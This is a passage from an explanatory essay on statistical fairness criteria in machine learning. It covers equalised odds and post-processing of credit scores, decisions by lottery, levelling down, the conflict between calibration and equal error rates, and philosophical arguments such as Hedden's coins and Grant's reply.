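Equalised odds is harder to achieve because both groups must have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. One threshold per group is enough only where the groups' ROC curves cross, and they may cross only at the two ends or at a point with poor error rates. If group A's curve lies above group B's, the score is more accurate for group A, and the lender has to move group A below its own curve by using two thresholds for that group. Applicants who score above the upper threshold get a loan, those below the lower one do not, and a lottery decides for those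 in between.

Under equalised odds, the best true positive rate available at any given false positive rate is that of the group with the lowest ROC curve. Predictions for every group are therefore only as accurate as those for the group where the score is least accurate. Hardt and colleagues see this as an incentive to improve predictions for that group.

### What it cost on credit scores

Hardt and colleagues tested the method on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, which ranged from 300 to 850. The people scored belonged to four groups: Asian, Black, Hispanic and non-Hispanic white. They counted as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months.

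"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" considers a lender that profits from lending to anyone with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. Borrowers with a credit score of 620, a common cut-off for the best loan terms, have that chance. A default costs such a lender about 4.6 times (82/18) as much as turning away a borrower who would have repaid.

| Policy | How the lender sets the thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
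|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | For each race, the score at which 82% do not default | 100% |
| Race-blind | One score for everyone, at which 82% overall do not default | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | The same share of non-defaulters qualifies in each race | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | The same shares of non-defaulters and of defaulters qualify, using lotteries | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | The same share of people qualifies in each race | 69.8% |

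Ignoring race costs this lender almost nothing, but it leaves Black people who would not default much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not. Equal opportunity closes that gap at a cost of 7.2% of the profit, less than a quarter of what demographic parity costs. Equalised odds costs nearly three times as much as equal opportunity. The scores are most accurate for white people, and under equalised odds the lender cannot use the extra accuracy.

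These percentages don't estimate what a real bank would lose, because they count default on any account, which is much more common than default on a particular new loan. At a score of 620, the chance of defaulting on a new loan was only about 2%. Hardt and colleagues used the broader definition because it shows the difference between their two metrics more clearly.

### Whether another method could cost less

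A fifth of the profit is a lot to give up, but designing a predictor to be fair from the start may not reduce the loss. Hardt and colleagues proved this for a Bayes optimal score, which is the true probability that Y = 1 given everything the lender knows about an applicant. No predictor that satisfies equalised odds or equal opportunity, however it is built, has a lower expected loss than the best such predictor obtained by post-processing this score.

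In the proof, the lender starts with any rival predictor that satisfies the metric. Before using it on an applicant, the lender replaces the applicant's details with those of a random person with the same score and group. The two people are equally likely to repay, so across many applicants the swap leaves the rival's error rates unchanged in every group. The rival's decisions now depend only on score and group, so the lender could have produced them by post-processing.

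Real scores only approximate the ideal one, so Hardt and colleagues also calculated how much an imperfect score can cost:

expected loss ≤ lowest possible expected loss + 2√2 × d

Here d measures how far the real score is from the ideal one. It is the largest difference, across every combination of group, outcome and threshold, between the share of people who pass under the real score and the share who would pass under the ideal score. If d is 0.01 and each mistake counts as a loss of 1, post-processing leads to at most 2.8 more mistakes per 100 decisions than the best fair predictor would make. In practice nobody has the ideal score, so nobody can calculate d exactly. The best fair predictor may also be inaccurate. Hardt and colleagues advise developers to try better features and more data first, and to use post-processing only when those are no longer an option.

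In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) showed that post-processing can fail badly when it starts from an unsuitable predictor. In a version of their example, half of all applicants repay, group membership matches the outcome 95% of the time, and one other feature matches it 90% of the time. The most accurate yes-or-no predictor uses only group membership. Post-processing can then equalise the error rates only by giving everyone the same chance of a yes, which makes the predictor wrong half the time. A predictor that used only the other feature would satisfy equalised odds and be wrong 10% of the time.

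This doesn't contradict the proof, because an ideal score would have reflected both features. But Woodworth and colleagues show that scores can fail in the same way when developers restrict a model to a few features, and some such restriction is essential when data are limited. They conclude that fairness has to be part of training. They also prove that finding the best fair predictor during training is computationally intractable in general, and propose a looser condition that is easier to meet.

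They also point out that error rates that are equal in a sample may not be equal in the population. They give a formula for a sample size large enough to distinguish a predictor with no gap from one with a gap of ten percentage points. For a lender whose applicants are divided as in the table, 95% confidence would require about 103,000 applicants. The formula is conservative and fewer would often be enough, but a lender with a few hundred applicants from a minority group can't be sure that it has equalised the rates.

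*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) examined whether such failures happen with real data, by testing the 2016 method that Hardt had helped to invent. That method had inspired hundreds of papers that claimed to improve on it, mostly by changing the training data or the training process. Cruz and Hardt tested 20 combinations of learning algorithms and fairness methods. They trained 11,000 models, mostly on American census data, to predict things such as income and employment.

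Cruz and Hardt argued that earlier comparisons had put post-processing at a disadvantage in two ways. Other methods usually left some gap in error rates, while post-processing removed all of it and so gave up more accuracy. Some of the other methods had also started from better models. They therefore wrote a version of post-processing that leaves a gap of any chosen size. They also introduced "unprocessing", which takes a model trained to be fair and resets its thresholds for accuracy alone, to find out how good its underlying scores are.

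They then took the most accurate model for each task and post-processed it. At every size of error-rate gap, it matched or beat all the other models, within the margin of error. Woodworth and colleagues' counterexamples did not seem to arise. However, in three of the five main census tasks, the most accurate model had been trained with a fairness method, so these methods can still help by producing better scores. The study covers only data in tables, not images or text, where it is harder to get close to an ideal score.

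More recent work mostly supports post-processing, with some caveats. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) finds it the most reliable way to reduce group disparities when developers train models on artificial records that protect people's privacy. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) extends the approach to control up to four metrics at once, and loosens the limits slightly where the data make them impossible to meet.

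Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested the version in Fairlearn, a widely used toolkit, in eight evaluations in areas such as lending, health and education. Two of the eight used the same law school data. When groups' shares of positive predictions initially differed by more than 20 percentage points, the adjustment reduced the difference in 9 of 14 cases. When they differed by less than 5 points, it increased the difference in 3 of 4. In the five cases where it had failed to reduce a large difference, it succeeded when Narla either left out very small groups or chose the thresholds using data that the model had not been trained on. A developer should do both anyway, and leave a predictor alone if it is already close to equal.

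### Deciding by lottery

Even when the method works as intended, equalised odds may mean that chance decides who gets a loan. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the 2003 credit data, in which scores run from 0 to 100. White applicants who scored between 25 and 49.5 all had a 50% chance of a loan, although those at the bottom of this range were 6.6 times as likely to default as those at the top. A white applicant who scored 24.5 had no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as one who scored 25. Black applicants whose loans were decided by lottery had a 97.2% chance, a probability given to no white applicant.

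Small and colleagues suggest letting the chance of approval rise smoothly between the two thresholds. In their tests on credit scores and COMPAS, this kept the groups' error rates equal without reducing accuracy. The smooth rise removes sudden jumps in the chance of approval and gives people a reason to improve their scores, but two people with the same record can still get different decisions.

Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, explain why deciding by lottery is troubling. People expect reasons for an important decision, and a lottery provides none that concern the applicant. It also makes the decision maker harder to hold to account. Narla met a version of this problem when identical runs of the Fairlearn software produced different results because nobody had fixed the random numbers it used. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) points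 out that applicants could ask the bank to keep running the model until it approved them. The bank can easily prevent this by drawing once for each applicant and keeping the result.

In the worked example, the lottery included all 780 people in group A whom the lender had previously approved. This weakens one defence of the 2016 method, that only borderline applicants enter the lottery and the lender doesn't know which of them will repay. As Weerts and colleagues note, a badly calibrated score may also be wrong about who is borderline, and nothing limits how wide the range of scores in the lottery can be.

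Lotteries also have advantages. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) observes that a coin toss between two equally deserving people is fair beforehand, but not afterwards, when one has won and the other has lost. The unequal outcome is easier to accept when the stakes are low and the toss is repeated, as when a shopping site orders its products, than when the toss decides who gets a job. But a fixed rule would also leave one of the two without the job, and it might reject the same kind of person every time. A lottery can also make a fair predictor more accurate. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives an example in which a randomised predictor satisfies demographic parity with fewer mistakes than any deterministic one.

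A lender can avoid lotteries by accepting a small gap in error rates. In an example from Cruz and Hardt, allowing a difference of five percentage points made the lottery unnecessary. The lender can also find out more about the people who are hard to classify. Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compare this to a hospital that keeps ordering tests until it is confident of a diagnosis. They tested the approach on four datasets, including a survey of 70,305 Mexican households used to predict poverty. With the same average amount of information per person, it could produce substantially lower error rates than randomising. The comparison assumes that every piece of information costs the same. It also leaves out the burden on people who have to answer more questions and give up more privacy, though the researchers acknowledge this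 burden.

### Different thresholds for different groups

Equal opportunity does not require deciding any cases by lottery, but it usually still needs a different threshold for each group. Critics object that this holds people to different standards because of their race or sex. For example, a lender that approves people with at least an 82% chance of repaying treats a bad loan as 82/18, or about 4.6, times as costly as turning away a good borrower. If it approves members of another group at 70%, the ratio for them is 70/30, or about 2.3, so it treats a bad loan to that group as about half as costly relative to turning away a good borrower.

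Weerts and colleagues argue that whether using different thresholds for different groups is justified depends on why the groups' scores differ. Suppose an employer predicts performance from past appraisals, and managers have marked every woman down by about the same amount. A single threshold then requires women to perform better than men to be selected, and a lower threshold for women removes that double standard.

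The case is less clear when the records are accurate but reflect past injustice, such as unequal schooling. A more lenient threshold might be fair compensation, but someone has to decide how much the injustice affected people's scores. If a score is less accurate for one group, changing the thresholds changes which mistakes the lender makes but doesn't make the score more accurate. The 2016 method chooses thresholds the same way in all three cases, using whichever ones equalise the rates with the least expected loss.

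Wilms and Heitz (2026) show in *Fairness vs Performance* that developers usually cannot avoid group-specific thresholds by making fairness part of training instead. They consider every possible decision rule and identify those with the best trade-offs between the decision maker's interests and fairness. For a wide range of metrics, including equal opportunity, these rules use group-specific thresholds, whatever technique produced them. In one of their examples, a system trained without access to the protected attribute still applied different thresholds to the groups.

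Rejecting group thresholds on principle therefore means accepting either less fairness by the chosen metric or a higher cost. Some metrics can require a rule that is harder to defend than group thresholds. For instance, the best rule that equalises positive predictive values may have to choose people who are less likely to repay over people in the same group who are more likely to.

### Levelling down

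When the lender in the worked example satisfied equal opportunity at 70%, it took loans away from 160 good borrowers in group A without benefiting anyone in group B. Philosophers call this levelling down, and its possibility is a well-known objection to valuing equality for its own sake. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that fairness methods routinely level down.

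Their example is a system that screens people for lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients. Its developers can start by labelling more borderline Black patients as high risk. This catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. At some point, labelling more of them as high risk would cause too many false alarms. If a gap remains, the developers can close it only by telling some white patients at high risk that they are at low risk. More cancers in white patients then go undetected, and no Black patient is better off.

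When developers ask for the most accurate predictor that makes the groups equal, as they usually do, the method raises one group's rate and lowers the other's. This is because changing decisions about borderline people reduces accuracy the least, and both groups contain such people. Mittelstadt and colleagues saw this pattern when they ran introductory examples from two toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. The usual reports don't show it because they give only the gap between groups and not each group's rate. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite Dominik Zietlow and others, who found that most fairness methods for computer vision reduced the average true positive rate in every group.

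Something similar happened when Meta, under a legal settlement, introduced a system to reduce differences between the groups of people who see certain advertisements. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested the system with real ads for opportunities. It reduced the differences that the settlement measured, but it also made the ads more expensive, so fewer people saw them.

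Most egalitarians care about how well off people are as well as about equality, so they can reject the cancer example without giving up on equality. Levelling down is also harder to avoid when there is a fixed amount to share. In an example from Weerts and colleagues, an employer has a limited number of interviews, so rejecting someone from one group makes room for someone from another. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates losses that scarcity forces on a group from losses caused only by the way a method enforces equality. The losses in the cancer example are of the second kind, because correctly warning a white patient takes nothing from a Black patient.

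Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "levelling up" instead, by requiring a minimum rate for every group. *OxonFair* (2024) describes software that lets a developer set a minimum, such as a true positive rate of 70% in every group, and then look for the most accurate predictor that meets it. Changing what is equalised would not be enough without a minimum. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that equalising, for example, the share of each group that reaches an acceptable standard of living could still reduce that share in every group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines equality with a separate minimum for each group, which rules out levelling down.

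Levelling up can also do harm. Suppose the lender in the worked example has only yes-or-no predictions, and raises group B's true positive rate to 90% by approving some of the applicants it had refused, chosen at random. It would approve 100 more people who would repay and about 267 more who would default. It would then lend to 73% of group B's defaulters, compared with 30% of group A's. Weerts and colleagues treat a loan as harmful to someone who cannot repay it, and by that standard more people in group B would lose than gain. A lender with scores could make fewer bad loans by choosing the most promising of the refused applicants.

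## Why equal error rates and calibration conflict

Equalising the lender's error rates widened the gap between the two groups' repayment rates. Before the adjustment, 92% of group A's borrowers and 78% of group B's would repay. Under equalised odds, the figures are 92% and 75%, so approval is an even weaker sign that someone in group B will repay. In 2016, several teams identified this conflict between equalising error rates and making predictions mean the same thing in every group.

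### Calibration and predictive parity

"Meaning the same thing" has two common definitions. Predictive parity applies to yes-or-no decisions and requires the same positive predictive value (PPV) in every group. Calibration within groups applies to scores and requires that, of the people in each group given score s, a share s have Y = 1. If a lender's scores are calibrated in this way, 70% of applicants who score 0.7 would repay in both group A and group B.

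Chouldechova uses "calibration" for the weaker condition that a given score corresponds to the same chance in both groups, whatever that chance is. COMPAS scores are not probabilities, so as they stand they can meet only this condition.

A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. Suppose the lender approves 400 people in each group, all of whom score either 0.6 or 0.9. In group A, 300 of them have the higher score, and in group B only 100 do. The scores are calibrated in both groups, but 82.5% of group A's borrowers repay and only 67.5% of group B's do.

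### The arithmetic of the conflict

For yes-or-no decisions, the conflict follows from an identity that links the false positive rate (FPR) to the true positive rate (TPR), the PPV and the base rate, p:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Group A in the original lender table shows why the identity holds. The lender approves 90% of the 800 repayers, which is 720 good loans. The PPV determines the ratio of bad loans to good ones, here 60/720, or one bad loan for every twelve good ones. That makes 60 bad loans, and dividing by the group's 200 defaulters gives a false positive rate of 30%. The identity expresses the same calculation in proportions.

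Now suppose the lender manages a true positive rate of 80% and a PPV of 90% in both groups.

| | Group A, original | Group B, original | Group A, TPR and PPV equal | Group B, TPR and PPV equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p/(1 − p) | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 1/12 | 2/7 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| TPR | 90% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| **FPR** | 30% | 20% | 35.6% | 8.9% |

The lender now makes one bad loan for every nine good ones in each group. That is 640 good loans and about 71 bad ones in group A, and 400 good loans and about 44 bad ones in group B. But group A has only 200 defaulters and group B has 500, so a defaulter in group A is four times as likely to get a loan as one in group B. Other values for the shared TPR and PPV would change both false positive rates, but group A's would still be four times group B's.

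Chouldechova derived an equivalent identity and concluded that a predictor with equal PPVs cannot have equal false positive and false negative rates when base rates differ. The exception is a predictor that makes no false positives, which few lenders or courts can achieve. If the lender approved half of the repayers in each group and no defaulters, both groups would have a PPV of 100%, a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of zero. A refusal would still be weaker evidence of default in group A, where 67% of the people refused would have repaid, compared with 33% in group B.

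Keeping PPVs equal while equalizing false positive rates can mean missing many more people who reoffend. Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS's false positive rate for Black defendants were lowered to the rate for white defendants, with PPVs held equal, the tool would have to give low scores to about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend, up from 28%. She suggests that letting PPVs differ may be preferable, at least in some cases.

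### The theorem for scores

A score carries more information than a yes or a no, but it does not escape the conflict. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three conditions:

- calibration within groups;
- balance for the positive class, meaning that people with Y = 1 have the same average score in each group;
- balance for the negative class, meaning the same for people with Y = 0.

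The balance conditions are a weaker version of equalised odds for scores, because they compare only average scores. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that all three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information predicts every outcome perfectly.

The proof is short. If scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who would repay. Let x be the average score of defaulters and y the average score of repayers. Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups, so for the lender's applicants:

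200x + 800y = 800

500x + 500y = 500

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every defaulter scores 0 and every repayer scores 1. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and have many solutions. One is to give everyone the base rate as their score, which satisfies all three conditions but doesn't help a lender tell repayers from defaulters.

The proof holds regardless of how the scores were produced or why the base rates differ. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a test for carriers of a disease that is more common in women. Unless the test is perfect, at least one of three things must be true: its probabilities are skewed for at least one sex, its average estimate for carriers differs by sex, or its average estimate for non-carriers differs by sex.

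The proof depends on the outcome having only two values. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, construct a case where the outcome can be anything from 0 to 1 and the conflict disappears. The predictor's only information is which half of the range a person's outcome falls in, and it predicts 0.25 for the lower half and 0.75 for the upper half. One group makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower half, and within each half both groups are spread evenly. The predictions are right on average for each group, and people with the same outcome get the same prediction, even though the groups' average outcomes differ and the predictor is far from perfect. The example is contrived, but it shows that the theorem does not automatically carry over to predictions of quantities such as income.

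Demographic parity also conflicts with equalised odds. If two groups have the same error rates, the gap between their approval rates equals the gap between their base rates multiplied by TPR − FPR. Closing the approval gap while base rates differ therefore requires TPR = FPR, which means the lender approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) derives both this conflict and the one between calibration and equal error rates from a common framework.

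### How far near-equality helps

Approximate equality is enough in practice, so it matters how quickly the conflict eases as the tolerance grows. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which the three conditions can hold to within 1% only if the base rates are within about 10.5 percentage points of each other or the average score of people with Y = 1 is at least about 0.895 in both groups. At a tolerance of 5%, the permitted gap in base rates grows to about 32 points. The lender's groups are 30 points apart, so at that tolerance the theorem doesn't rule anything out for them.

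That apparent freedom comes more from a loose proof than from any real room to satisfy the conditions. Solving the lender's two equations with 5% slack in every condition shows that group B's repayers would still need an average score of at least about 0.86, and few lenders can predict that well.

The room grows as predictions improve. With a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% in both groups, the lender's PPVs would be 98.7% and 95%, a gap that many people would tolerate. Elzayn and Goldin make this relationship exact for any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole:

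difference in meaning + difference in errors = mean squared error × (group A's share of repayers − group A's share of defaulters)

The first term is a weighted sum of the gaps in repayment between people with the same score. The second is a weighted sum of the gaps in average score between people with the same outcome. Group A supplies 61.5% of the lender's repayers and 28.6% of its defaulters, so the total is about a third of the mean squared error. For the original yes-or-no decisions, the first term is about 0.028 and the second about 0.022, for a total of about 0.050. If the lender eliminates one term without becoming more accurate, the other rises to about 0.050. In tests on COMPAS data, methods that reduced one kind of gap tended to increase another, and they raised the total because they made predictions less accurate. The terms can be negative, so gaps in opposite directions cancel,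 and a small total does not guarantee small gaps.

*The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) reports more encouraging results. In its experiments, large sets of models satisfied three fairness constraints at once within a small margin of error, despite unequal base rates and imperfect predictions. This is consistent with the theorems, because when base rates differ modestly and the model is fairly accurate, the constraints need to be violated only slightly. The results are less reassuring for the lender, whose groups' base rates differ by 30 points.

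The theorems also assume fixed base rates, but people may change their behaviour in response to the rule. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes a model by Jung and others in which people decide whether to obey the law partly based on how the rule will classify them. In this model, if the evidence about individuals is equally informative in each group, the rule that minimises crime has equal error rates but does not necessarily satisfy predictive parity.

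### What calibration still permits

A lender can equalise one kind of error between groups while keeping its scores calibrated. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) show how in *On Fairness and Calibration*, using average scores in place of error rates. Suppose 80% of group A and 50% of group B repay, and repayers score 0.90 on average in group A and 0.85 in group B. If the scores are calibrated, defaulters must average 0.40 in group A and 0.15 in group B. The lender then picks half of group A at random and replaces their scores with the group's repayment rate, 0.80. Group A's repayers now average 0.85, the same as group B's, and the scores are still calibrated.

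This is a strange way to treat people fairly. It levels down, because the lender throws away good information about half of group A and does nothing for group B. It also raises the average score of group A's defaulters from 0.40 to 0.60, which widens the gap between the groups' defaulters from 25 points to 45. Pleiss and colleagues prove that, if neither group's original scores can be improved, no other method can keep calibration and equalise the chosen error while making fewer errors. Equalising a second kind of error as well would require perfect prediction.

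Sometimes a calibrated lender cannot equalise even one error rate. If group B's repayers had an average score of 0.75, the lender could not lower group A's average to match, because discarding every score in group A would still leave its repayers at 0.80. Pleiss and colleagues had this problem with COMPAS when they tried to equalise the average scores of people who did not reoffend. They conclude that better data on the group with worse predictions would do more good.

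Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, found a less wasteful compromise. They require the score to be calibrated, but require equal error rates only from the decisions that result when someone applies a threshold to it. The lender's equalised-odds decisions show how this works. Give each applicant a score equal to the repayment rate among people in the same group who received the same decision:

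| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Refused | 0.60 | 0.27 |

These scores are calibrated by construction. A bank that applied a single threshold of 0.7 would approve exactly the people in the top row, with equal error rates. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem still holds, because repayers in the two groups have different average scores. Predictive parity fails, since the PPVs are 92% and 75%. The method also depends on the threshold, because a bank that required an 82% chance of repayment would reject everyone in group B.

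Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar used richer data to produce new COMPAS scores that were calibrated and gave equal error rates at the chosen cut-off. In a simulated lending problem, they equalised true positive rates between more and less educated applicants at 72.7%, and also requiring calibration did not cost the lender any more.

### Weaker relatives of calibration

Another response is to require a weaker condition than calibration. The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed base rate tracking, which requires the gap between a group's average score and its base rate to be the same for every group. A lender may then score group A higher on average than group B, but only by the difference between their base rates. Calibration implies base rate tracking, because calibrated scores average out to the base rate. Base rate tracking does not imply calibration, because a lender that added 0.1 to every calibrated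 score would still track base rates, but its scores would no longer be calibrated.

Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) proved in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that the conflict remains under this weaker demand. With x and y as before, group A's average score is 0.2x + 0.8y and group B's is 0.5x + 0.5y. The difference is 0.3(y − x), and base rate tracking requires it to be 0.3. So y − x must be 1, which again means perfect prediction.

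Stewart and colleagues report the same result for a version that divides the average score by the base rate instead of subtracting, but that version has an exception. If a yes counts as a score of 1 and a no as 0, the lender that approves half of the repayers in each group and no defaulters has average scores of 0.40 and 0.25, each half of the group's base rate. The ratio and the error rates are therefore equal across groups, even though the base rates differ and the lender misses half of the repayers.

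Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, weaken calibration differently. Their criterion, Spanning, requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores given to its members. It rules out, for example, a tool that gives every member of a group more than a 25% chance of reoffending when only 25% of them reoffend. Calibration implies Spanning, and Spanning is compatible with equalised odds even when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect.

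Spanning is compatible with equalised odds, but it is so easy to satisfy that it keeps little of what makes calibration attractive. Any yes-or-no predictor that accepts at least one person and refuses at least one in each group satisfies it. Nielsen and Stewart acknowledge that the criterion is weak and offer it as one requirement among others. They argue that nobody can game Spanning and equalised odds together, because guaranteeing equal error rates while assigning only ones and zeros would require knowing who has Y = 1. But a lender that tossed a coin for every applicant would come very close to equal error rates in large groups, and would almost certainly satisfy Spanning.

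### Whether fairness itself is impossible

Ben Green and Lily Hu objected to the common description of these results as showing that fairness is impossible, because the theorems concern statistical criteria and fairness is a broader idea. Chouldechova had likewise called fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The theorems imply that fairness is impossible only if a fair predictor must satisfy both calibration and equalised odds. Stewart and colleagues reason in the opposite direction and conclude that base rate tracking and equalised odds cannot both be necessary for fairness.

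Matsui Smola and Smola make the more sweeping claim that no checklist can certify fairness. They infer this from a proof that two groups can pass any finite list of criteria and still differ in a way that some further criterion would detect. The mathematics is sound, but they count any difference between the groups' data as unfairness, and the difference that the further criterion detects might have no moral importance.

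The theorems force a choice on anyone who makes imperfect predictions about groups with different base rates. They don't determine which criterion to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues expressly decline to recommend one. A court can't avoid the choice by dropping the software, because a judge's risk estimates would be subject to the same theorem.

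## Whether fairness requires equal error rates

The choice between equal error rates and calibration would be easy if fairness required only one of them. Several philosophers think it does, and they usually pick calibration. The best-known argument is in Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), which considers eleven metrics, including equalised odds, predictive parity and demographic parity, and argues that fairness requires none of them, except perhaps calibration within groups.

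### Coins and rooms

Hedden imagines randomly giving each person in a population a biased coin and then randomly assigning them to room A or room B. A label on each coin gives its true chance of landing heads. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads, so Y = 1 means heads. The predictor uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. No other method could be expected to do as well.

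In room A, 12 people each have a coin labelled with a 0.75 chance of heads, and eight each have a coin labelled 0.125. In room B, ten people each have a coin labelled 0.6, and ten each have a coin labelled 0.4. Suppose the coins in each group land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10 / 20 = 50% | 10 / 20 = 50% |
| True positive rate | 9 / 10 = 90% | 6 / 10 = 60% |
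| False positive rate | 3 / 10 = 30% | 4 / 10 = 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 9 / 12 = 75% | 6 / 10 = 60% |
| Share predicted heads | 12 / 20 = 60% | 10 / 20 = 50% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The predictor violates ten of the eleven metrics. It satisfies the other one, calibration, because people who score 0.75 get heads 75% of the time, and the same holds for every other score. The impossibility theorems cannot explain this result, since the two rooms have the same base rate.

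The argument against equalised odds then has three premises:

1. The predictor treats nobody unfairly because of their room.
2. The predictor violates equalised odds.
3. If a fair predictor can violate a metric, fairness does not require that metric.

The second premise can be checked by arithmetic, and the third follows from what "require" means. The first is hard to deny, because the predictor doesn't use the rooms and relies on the best possible evidence, which has nothing to do with who is in which room. Someone might object that a guess about a coin can't be unfair, since nothing depends on it. Hedden answers that we could attach prizes and penalties to the predictions, and still nobody would be treated worse because of their room.

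Hedden also makes the argument without coins, by imagining that we take any calibrated predictor of, say, reoffending and randomly sort the people it scores into two rooms. The error rates could differ between the rooms, depending on who ends up in each. Injustice may have shaped these people's lives and records, but the predictor would not be unfair to anyone because of their room.

This proves that a gap in error rates can arise without unfairness, which is enough for the argument, but it does less to defend COMPAS. If each room held thousands of people, a random split would produce nearly identical error rates, so a gap like 45% versus 23% would be overwhelming evidence that something other than chance had separated the groups.

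Hedden accepts that races differ from the rooms in the example, because race affects people's features and behavior and has been a basis of oppression. Hedden also allows that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness, and limits the conclusion to the predictor itself. A court could use fair predictions unfairly, or use them in an unjust society, and the best remedy might then be to change something other than the predictor. Hedden compares this to a congestion charge that falls hardest on poor drivers, which a city could keep while cutting poorer people's taxes.

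### Two replies to the coins

*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply to Hedden that Hertweck wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. Anyone can discover a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times. A court can't release the same defendant a thousand times, so it has to rely on what other people with similar records did. Hertweck and colleagues accept that Hedden's argument works for predictions based on one person's own data, but deny that it extends to predictions based on many people's data, which includes almost all machine learning. They conclude that equalised odds might still be necessary there.

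The two kinds of prediction do differ, but the difference does not seem to matter here. Hedden's second example can use an ordinary predictor trained on thousands of other people, and the gap in error rates between random rooms is still not unfair, because the rooms have no connection with the evidence. Race is connected with the evidence through schools, policing and wages, so a better reply would explain why that connection makes unequal error rates unfair.

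David Gray Grant, another philosopher, offered such an explanation in 2023 by changing what counts as an error. Ordinary equalised odds classifies people by what happened, so if a person's coin is labelled 0.6 and lands tails, a prediction of heads is a false positive. Grant classifies people by whether they qualified for the decision at the time it was made. If the right rule is to predict heads for any coin with a bias above 0.5, everyone with a 0.6 coin qualifies, including the four people whose coins landed tails. By this standard the predictor makes no errors in either room, so it satisfies the revised version of equalised odds.

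In a bail hearing, a defendant would qualify for release if their true chance of reoffending was low enough. Releasing them would not count as an error even if they went on to reoffend. A court would violate the revised metric if it recognised low-risk defendants less often in one group than in another.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes. Someone in a poor neighbourhood who would certainly repay a loan may look to the lender just like neighbours who would default, while an equally reliable person from a rich neighbourhood does not have this problem. Grant calls this "evidentiary unfairness" and thinks it is common. The lender's scores can be calibrated and still miss many more of the reliable people in the poor neighbourhood than in the rich one.

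The coins case does not count against Grant's version, which identifies a complaint that seems worth taking seriously. But nobody can check whether a predictor satisfies it, because although ProPublica could count arrests, no record shows a defendant's true chance of reoffending. Grant accepts that people cannot always tell whether their procedures are fair. The view also depends on each person having a definite chance of reoffending, regardless of what the court knows, and philosophers disagree about whether such chances exist. A developer who used the 2016 method to equalise the observed error rates could easily leave the rates Grant cares about unequal.

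### Error rates and easy cases

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) makes a more practical objection that applies when groups really do differ. Suppose a lender has calibrated scores and approves everyone with at least a 60% chance of repaying.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a 95% chance (approved) | 200 | 0 |
| Applicants with a 70% chance (approved) | 100 | 100 |
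| Applicants with a 40% chance (refused) | 100 | 100 |
| **True positive rate** | 260 / 300 = 87% | 70 / 110 = 64% |
| **False positive rate** | 40 / 100 = 40% | 30 / 90 = 33% |

Two people with the same chance of repaying get the same decision, whichever group they belong to. The difference in true positive rates comes entirely from the 200 very safe applicants in group A. If those applicants had gone to another bank, the two groups would have had identical error rates, although the lender would have treated everyone else the same.

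To raise group B's true positive rate to 87%, the lender would have to approve about 63 of its applicants with a 40% chance of repaying, and about 38 of those would default. It would still refuse everyone in group A with the same chance of repaying.

How a lender treats people near the threshold, or margin, shows what standard it applies. Error rates also count people far from the threshold, so they depend on how many easy cases each group contains. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality.

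Corbett-Davies and Goel found the same pattern in Broward County. They estimated each defendant's risk of rearrest for a violent offence, and supposed that a court would detain everyone whose risk was at least 25%. That threshold makes sense if society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime. The least harmful way to equalise false positive rates would be to set the threshold at 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round, but its argument works only in this order.) The court would then detain a white defendant with an 18% risk but release a Black defendant with a 30% risk.

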